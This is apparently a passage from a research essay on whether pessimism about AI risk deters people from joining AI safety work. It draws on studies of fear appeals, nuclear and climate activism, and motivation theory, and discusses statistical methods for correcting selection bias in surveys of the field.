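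Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, varied probability and control separately. They had 153 students who smoked read invented educational essays that differed in how likely and how serious they made smoking-related illness sound, how much they said quitting would reduce the danger, and how able they said the reader was to quit. Students were more inclined to quit if the essay made illness seem more likely, and also if it made quitting seem more effective.

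This may not apply directly to AI, because the essays gave the probability of illness for people who keep smoking, so a higher number meant that quitting would achieve more. A high overall risk estimate, unlike a conditional one such as Soares's, can mean that a person expects safety work to fail. The closest comparison would be an essay telling smokers that they will probably get lung cancer whether or not they quit, but health campaigns have no reason to write one.

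### Activists and survivalists

Nuclear war is a better comparison, because no one person can prevent it and many people in the 1980s thought it likely. In a 1983 study, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared the public with antinuclear activists and with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food. The table gives their main findings as described in Fiske's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and in *Scared stiff*.

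| | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|
| Is nuclear war likely? | More likely than the public thinks | Fairly likely |
| Can people prevent it? | Yes | No |
| Can people survive it? | No | Yes |
| How worried are they? | More than the public | Not very |
| Who is responsible for it? | Governments cause the danger, but citizens should prevent it | Historical forces |

Both groups thought war was a real prospect, and each worked on the part of the problem it believed it could affect. People's beliefs about prevention, rather than a high estimate of the danger, predicted which kind of action they took and whether they tried to prevent the war at all.

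Tyler and McGraw's sample of Chicago residents put the chance of nuclear war at about one half, while a Pittsburgh survey found an average of one third. If the activists thought war was more likely than ordinary Chicagoans did, many of them were probably campaigning even though their estimates were above the 50% at which p(1−p) peaks.

A smaller study, *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism* (Darland, 1985), had similar results. It compared 34 activists from East Lansing, Michigan, with 59 other people. The activists thought nuclear war was more likely and were more confident that political action works. But the groups were poorly matched, since the activists were nine years older on average and most of the others were students taking a course on social movements. Fiske also mentions her own 1983 survey, which doesn't fit the finding that activists expect war more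 than others do. She regards that finding as unsettled, whereas studies have repeatedly found that activists have a stronger sense of political efficacy.

These comparisons don't establish that confidence leads to activism. Campaigning may itself build confidence, because people who campaign meet others who do and see small successes, and staying at home may make people less hopeful. *Scared stiff* suggests that people who would rather not think about nuclear war find it convenient to feel powerless. If the same is true of AI, some people who call safety work futile settled on that reason after they had already decided against the work.

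Another survey that Fiske reviews included a group labeled altruistic fatalists, who thought nuclear war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They weren't apathetic, but a survey of peace campaigners would have missed them. Hopeless respondents could also become hedonists, who thought the coming war justified immediate pleasure. Potential entrants who despair of AI safety could similarly move to global health or pursue pleasure instead.

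Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesnt Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear-War*, attributed the public's inaction to the sense that one person's actions make no difference. They added that this sense can stop people from distinguishing real threats from false ones. That is plausible, since people who think they can't affect a threat have little reason to estimate it accurately. Some people who stay out of AI safety because it seems futile may therefore have no firm risk estimate, and a survey would not identify them as pessimists.

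Hope also seems to have affected the size of the peace movement. According to *Scared stiff*, the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals attracted millions of new activists in 1982 because it offered something credible to do. By 1985 many had lost faith in the freeze. Some found other approaches, and others dropped out. The article gives no figures for this, and it was written to persuade organisers to offer more hope.

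More recent research hasn't settled the matter. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) identifies 256 studies published since the Cold War, many of them one-off projects that didn't build on each other.

### Gloom and fatalism about the climate

Studies of climate change have used much larger samples. *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) used two surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay for measures against it, while those who thought it unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay. This is the same pattern as among the smokers, in which danger motivates people and lack of control discourages them, but here an experimenter didn't supply the beliefs. The surveys can't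 show whether the beliefs came before the behaviour, and some people may call the problem unstoppable to excuse not paying.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants received one of eleven interventions or, in the control group, read a passage of literature. One intervention, a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention.

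The last task took more effort. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree to be planted for each page completed. Participants completed 5.2 pages on average. Those who had read the gloomy message earned fewer trees than the control group.

This could be a small-scale example of the falling side of the curve, where alarmed people pass on the warning but see little point in planting a tree. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention helplessness as a possible explanation. They also suggest that participants may have had less patience for a tedious task because the interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete. Adjusting for time removed some of the negative effects, but not all.

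The other results favour the more mundane explanation. Tree planting also fell among people who had read an appeal to join in and work together, and among those who had written a letter to a child about what they were doing for the climate. Neither is an obvious cause of despair, and the letter raised support for climate policy more than anything else tested. The experiment didn't measure helplessness, so it is weak evidence that gloom makes people feel their efforts are futile.

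It is better evidence that the same message can affect easy and demanding actions differently. Something similar happened in 1983 when American television showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack. Fiske reports that people felt more hopeless afterwards, whether or not they had watched it. Yet many called an antinuclear phone line or contacted campaign groups, mostly for information. Few wrote to Congress or the White House, and the film didn't change people's views on arms policy or their estimates of how likely war was.

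The gloomy climate message also reduced support for climate policy among people who doubted that climate change was real. Despair presumably wasn't the reason, since they didn't believe in the problem. If the most alarming warnings about AI put off some potential entrants, many of them may be sceptics whom the warnings annoyed.

### Atkinson's model of motivation

The p(1−p) curve appeared in psychology long before anybody applied it to AI safety. In *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior* (1957), John Atkinson tried to explain which tasks people choose and how hard they work at them. He proposed that

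motivation = M × P × I

where M is how much a person wants to achieve things in general, P is the chance of success, and I is the incentive, meaning the pride that success would bring. He assumed that people take more pride in harder tasks and set I equal to 1−P. Motivation is then M·P(1−P), which is highest when the chance of success is 50%.

Fear of failure works in the opposite direction. If F is its strength, the total becomes (M−F)·P(1−P). For someone who fears failure more than they want success, the curve turns upside down, so they most dislike even odds and prefer either a task they are almost sure to manage or one so hard that failing at it is no disgrace.

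Later tests partly supported the model. In 1960 Atkinson and George Litwin let students throw rings at a peg from any distance they liked. Students with a strong wish to achieve and little anxiety about tests favoured the middle distances, as the model predicts. It also predicts that anxious students will stand very near or very far away, but they mostly chose the middle too, though less consistently. In 1975 Yaacov Trope and Philip Brickman separated a task's difficulty from how much it revealed about a person's ability, and found that people tended to choose the more revealing tasks. Tasks of medium difficulty may therefore attract people because they reveal the most.

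The model did worse at predicting effort. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who studied goals at work and in the laboratory for decades, found that people performed better as their goals became harder. Performance levelled off or fell only when people reached the limit of their ability or lost commitment to the goal. Effort therefore seems to hold up until the person abandons the goal, rather than rising and falling smoothly as the goal gets harder.

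Even strong support for Atkinson's formula would be weak evidence for the logistic model of safety work, because the two reach p(1−p) for different reasons. Atkinson's curve falls as tasks become easy because easy successes bring no pride, but preventing extinction is just as valuable when it turns out to be easy. If we hold the incentive I fixed, motivation in his formula becomes proportional to P. If P is the chance that humanity survives, people would then become steadily less motivated as their risk estimate rose from zero, and the field would be made up mostly of optimists.

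Atkinson's P was also the chance of succeeding at one's own task. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% may still have an even chance of finishing a useful study, and could find the daily work as absorbing as a colleague who puts the risk at 20% does.

### From brushing teeth to changing careers

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that people act less when they think action is useless. It appears in experiments and surveys, among smokers, peace activists and people worried about the climate. Believing that a threat is likely is, on its own, more often associated with action than with inaction. So whether participation in AI safety rises with risk estimates and then falls at very high ones (an inverted U) probably depends on how many of the people with very high estimates also think they have no influence.

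Fewer people could join the field at very high risk estimates even if higher estimates made everyone who thinks safety work helps more likely to join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the people who think the work helps join when their estimate is 30%, and 20% join when it is 95%. Among people who think it doesn't help, 1% join at either estimate. If half of all people at 30% think the work helps, 5.5% of the whole group join. If a quarter of those at 95% think so, 5.8% join, so entry barely changes. If only a tenth of them think so, 2.9% join, so entry falls. Research on other threats can't show what share of people with high estimates think safety work helps, because that depends on what they believe about AI.

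The effect sizes are also hard to apply to careers in AI safety. In about four fifths of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify by timing, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message. Frightening messages had about half as much effect on behaviour that people must repeat (0.21) as on something they do once (0.43), and a career is an extreme case of repeated behaviour. Many experiments also record only what people intend to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles. Only one of them measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening material made no difference.

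These studies also didn't concentrate on people who were nearly certain of disaster. The average estimates of the chance of nuclear war were between a third and a half, and *Scared stiff* notes that experiments on fear almost always use calm audiences, partly because terrifying people would be unethical. The results are therefore more informative about someone who thinks disaster is 50% likely than about someone who thinks it is 99% likely.

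A job also differs from activism in ways that could make hopelessness matter more or less. The activists in these studies often only wrote to their representatives or gave money, which takes much less hope to justify than changing careers. But a researcher earns a salary and can find the work interesting, so one who has lost hope has reasons to stay that an unpaid campaigner lacks.

Averages may also mislead, because few people ever join a movement. Darland notes that the largest disarmament march in American history, in New York in June 1982, drew an estimated 750,000 people, or about a third of one percent of the population. A message could discourage most of its audience and still recruit the few who go on to do the work. Thousands of antinuclear activists traced their start to a speech by the physician Helen Caldicott, who described in detail what a small nuclear warhead would do to the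 town where she was speaking. *Scared stiff* credits the speech with reviving the commitment of people who were already active, but guesses that it left others in the hall more numb.

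## Could the curve be measured, and should outsiders correct for it?

Existing surveys don't show whether the entry curve falls at high risk estimates. Larger surveys of the same people wouldn't show it either, because very different combinations of entry curve and potential entrants can produce the same field.

### Four populations, one field

Suppose a complete and honest survey finds that estimates in the field follow Beta(2,5), with a mean of 29%. Any row of this table could have produced that result, by the rule for Beta distributions.

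| Potential entrants | Their mean | Chance of joining | Selection bias | Mean of those who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,4) | 20% | 4p(1−p) | +9 points | 10% |
| Beta(1,5) | 17% | p | +12 points | 14% |
| Beta(2,4) | 33% | 1−p | −5 points | 43% |
| Beta(2,5) | 29% | the same for everyone | none | 29% |

An outsider who assumes one-sided entry would lower the field's average by 12 points. But if pessimism puts people off at every level, as in the third row, the right correction is to raise the average by 5 points.

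Interviewing more members can't settle which row is true. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues point out in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (2019) that researchers can rarely detect selection bias from the sample alone. According to *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015), recovering the whole population's distribution generally requires assuming its mathematical form. Assuming a form isn't enough here, because all four populations have the same one, a Beta distribution.

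Data on the people who stayed out would distinguish the four cases, as the last column shows. That column assumes that the most willing people always join. If only a few potential entrants join, the average among the rest is close to the population average, which also differs across the four cases.

### Undoing a known curve

If somebody knew the entry curve, they could reverse its effect. A member who had a one-in-ten chance of joining stands for ten potential entrants, so they count ten times. The estimated average among all potential entrants is then

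Σ p/e(p) ÷ Σ 1/e(p)

where both sums run over the members of the field. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose a field has five people with estimates of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 80%, and entry is proportional to p(1−p). Weighting each person by 1/(p(1−p)) to correct for this gives weights of 11.1, 6.3, 4.8, 4 and 6.3. The table shows the plain and weighted averages, and how they change when a sixth person joins.

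| Members | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| The five | 38% | 33% |
| The five and someone at 99% | 48% | 83% |
| The five and someone at 1% | 32% | 9% |

A person at 99% or 1% rarely joins under this curve, so one who does gets a weight of 101, about three quarters of the total. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes two common remedies, setting a minimum entry probability or dropping people whose entry probability is extreme, and warns that both make the result more arbitrary. If we gave the person at 99% the same weight as someone at 90%, the weighted average would fall from 83% to 50%. If we dropped them, it would return to 33%.

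Large samples can have the same problem. In the first row of the four-population table, the weights have infinite variance because people with estimates very close to zero occasionally join and get enormous weights. *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (Zhou, 2020) found in simulations that a few very large weights can make estimates both biased and unstable. Methods that concentrate on people with middling probabilities did better, but they give little weight to the extremes we want to study here.

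Weighting fails completely if the ceiling is strict. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) lists the assumption that everyone in the population has some chance of taking part. If nobody with a risk estimate above 90% joins, weighting cannot show whether such people make up 1% or 40% of potential entrants.

Nobody knows the curve, and estimating it requires data on people who didn't join. Tudball and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a health study of over 500,000 volunteers who differ from other Britons in education, health and age. Researchers have no individual records for people who didn't volunteer, so they can't estimate the weights.

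### Asking people before they choose

Selection into AI safety may be easier to study than selection into UK Biobank, because many potential entrants identify themselves by applying to programmes. MATS (2026), a research fellowship, has application data from five cohorts and analysed its own selection process, reporting about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. If programmes like this asked every applicant for a risk estimate, researchers could compare those who later work in the field with those who don't. Reviewers shouldn't see the answers, or applicants might give the estimate they think reviewers want.

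A survey of applicants would miss people who had already given up, because applicants have decided that the work might be worth doing. A better survey would start with students on introductory courses, audiences at public talks or a random sample of AI researchers, and contact them again after a year or two. It would need to count applications as well as jobs, since someone who applied and was rejected wasn't kept out by a belief that the work was futile.

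Surveyors should also ask about risk, influence and stakes separately. In his 2021 survey, Bensinger asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. Someone who is certain of catastrophe but thinks research could never have prevented it should answer close to 0%, the same as someone who expects no catastrophe.

A clearer survey might ask people to estimate the risk given the work they expect from others, and then the risk if the field were twice as large. Suppose one person answers 50% and 45%, and another answers 95% and 94%. The first expects a larger benefit in percentage points, but both think doubling the field would lower the log-odds by about 0.2. If the second person stays out of the field, the flatness of the logistic curve near 95% could explain why. Someone who answered 95% both times would think more work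 of the present kind is useless.

The question about stakes might ask how bad the outcome would be and what the person would give up to work on preventing it. People mean different things by "catastrophe". In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which covered the 2026 summit, one respondent put the chance of extinction below 10%, saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose control, and added that this loss of control might not make the future bad.

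Researchers also need to follow people who leave. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) observes that programmes can easily count applications, placements and career changes, but find it much harder to see what happens later. Placement statistics would count someone as a success even if, like one person the paper describes, they arrived ready to make a major life change for the field, burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path.

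### Testing for a fall at the top

Researchers could test whether entry falls at high estimates if they had data on both joiners and non-joiners. The usual method is to fit a quadratic curve, e = a + bp + cp², and report an inverted U if c is negative and statistically significant. Simonsohn argues in *Two-lines* (2017) that this test is invalid. A quadratic has to turn somewhere, so a relationship that rises steeply and then levels off can pass the test without ever falling. In some of his simulations, the method found a U shape every time when there was none.

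An invented example shows how this could happen with AI risk estimates. Suppose 60% of potential entrants put the risk at 0%, 20% put it at 30%, 15% put it at 60% and 5% put it at 90%. Nobody in the first group joins the field, and one in ten people in each of the other groups does.

| Risk estimate | True chance of joining | Chance on the best-fitting quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
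| 30% | 10% | 8.8% |
| 60% | 10% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.4% |

The fitted quadratic peaks at a risk estimate of about 59% and then falls, although true entry is flat above 30%. With enough data, the squared term would be statistically significant, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that pessimists were staying away.

Simonsohn's *Bending Over Backwards* (2025) criticises a real case, a study of AI use and creativity in 188 pairs of workers and supervisors. The study reported that creativity was highest among workers who used AI moderately. However, 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the scale for AI use and fewer than 10% were near the top. The steep rise at the bottom made the fitted curve bend down at the top, and Simonsohn's own test found no significant U shape (p = 0.81, where p measures statistical significance, not risk). Risk estimates among AI researchers are even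 more concentrated at the bottom, so the same mistake would be easy to make with them.

His test fits two separate straight lines, one for low values and one for high values. An inverted U requires a significant upward slope in the first and a significant downward slope in the second. A procedure he calls "Robin Hood" divides the data at a point chosen to strengthen whichever line has the weaker evidence. The lines needn't meet. Simonsohn added a requirement that the standard errors allow for different amounts of noise at different estimates after a reader found a case where the test gave false positives about 20% of the time.

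Even a valid test needs enough people with very high risk estimates. Suppose 10% of people who put the risk at 60% join the field, but only 5% of those who put it above 90% do. A survey would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 1% of AI researchers are above 90%, a random sample would have to include about 43,000 researchers, more than thirty times as many as answered the 2023 question. Researchers could instead use a short screening question to find very worried people and interview more of them, as long as they chose whom to interview without regard to who had joined the field.

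### What else could produce the pattern

Even if people with the highest risk estimates entered the field less often, that wouldn't prove that a sense of futility was the reason. If it was, the difference should mostly disappear when researchers compare people who think their work would have equal influence.

People also change their minds after joining, which can make a field more worried than the population it draws from even without selection. Espín's classroom survey of more than 500 students suggests one way to separate the two effects. Economics students reported being more self-interested than others from their first year, which looks like selection. But only the senior students were more likely to think that higher unemployment benefits would make people unwilling to work, which looks like an effect of studying economics. Comparing new and experienced safety researchers in the same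 way would help, though the experienced group can also differ because some people have left.

Burnout is easy to mistake for a sense of futility. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (Hazell, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Burnout affected 59% of them, 29% reported hopelessness or depression, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Those who felt hopeless could have felt that way about their own lives or careers without thinking that catastrophe was certain. A commenter collected similar figures for early-career academics, including a survey in which 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Most academics don't work on preventing extinction, so insecure jobs and long hours could explain much of the distress in both groups.

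Burnout could also make the curve fall at the highest risk estimates, but for the opposite reason to futility. A programme manager quoted in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* suggests that the moral stakes make it harder for people to stop working. If people with the highest estimates find it hardest to rest, they may burn out and leave because they think their work matters so much. If an exit survey's only question were whether someone felt hopeless, its results would not distinguish these people from those who had concluded that nothing would help.

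The number of places also limits entry. MATS made offers to about one in eighteen of its summer applicants. If reviewers accept people regardless of their risk estimates, the limit makes the field smaller without changing the shape of the entry curve. But MATS found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other types of reference, and people with those references may have unusual views about the risk. A researcher should therefore separately measure who applies, who gets an offer and who accepts.

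### Reporting a range

For now, an outsider can report how much the estimated population average depends on the entry curve. When the field's estimates follow a Beta(2,5) distribution, which has an average of 29%, the four curves give population averages from 17% to 33%.

Outsiders can also get a range without choosing a curve. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, use a method by Aronow and Lee that assumes only a limit on how unequal people's chances of taking part are. They studied 847 students from the Aymara minority in Chile who took a university admissions test and averaged 502 points. If no Aymara student was more than nine times as likely to take the test as any other, the average for all Aymara students would be between 410 and 591. Assuming that the whole group's scores are symmetrically distributed narrows this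 to 426–578.

By the same method, a Beta(2,5) field could come from a population whose average estimate is anywhere from 22% to 36%, if nobody is more than three times as likely to join as anybody else. If the limit is nine times, the range is 16% to 44%. Tudball and colleagues show how to narrow such ranges with facts about the whole population, such as the response rate or average age.

A cruder version needs only the mean and standard deviation of the answers. If the most likely person is γ times as likely to be in the sample as the least likely, the population's average can differ from the sample's by at most

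standard deviation × (γ − 1)/(2√γ)

The summit attendees averaged 34%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The average among everyone who could have been in that sample is between about 26% and 43% if γ is 2, and between 20% and 48% if γ is 3. These ranges leave out the sampling error from having only 59 respondents.

We can also use the formula in reverse. For selection alone to turn a population averaging 16%, like the surveyed AI researchers, into a group averaging 34% with this spread, some people would have to be nearly four times as likely as others to be in the group. That is quite believable for an invited gathering of people who work on the danger, so a commenter on the summit survey was reasonable to say that the summit's average is probably higher than that of AI researchers in general.

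That comparison doesn't justify lowering the field's figure by default. The 16% describes researchers who mostly don't work on safety, and potential entrants may already have been more worried than that. An outsider who applies a correction should name the population and show the result under at least three entry curves: one that keeps rising, one that levels off and one that falls at very high risk estimates. The evidence for the rise is much better than for the fall, so they could reasonably give the first two more weight. The result would still estimate what potential entrants believe, not how large the danger is.
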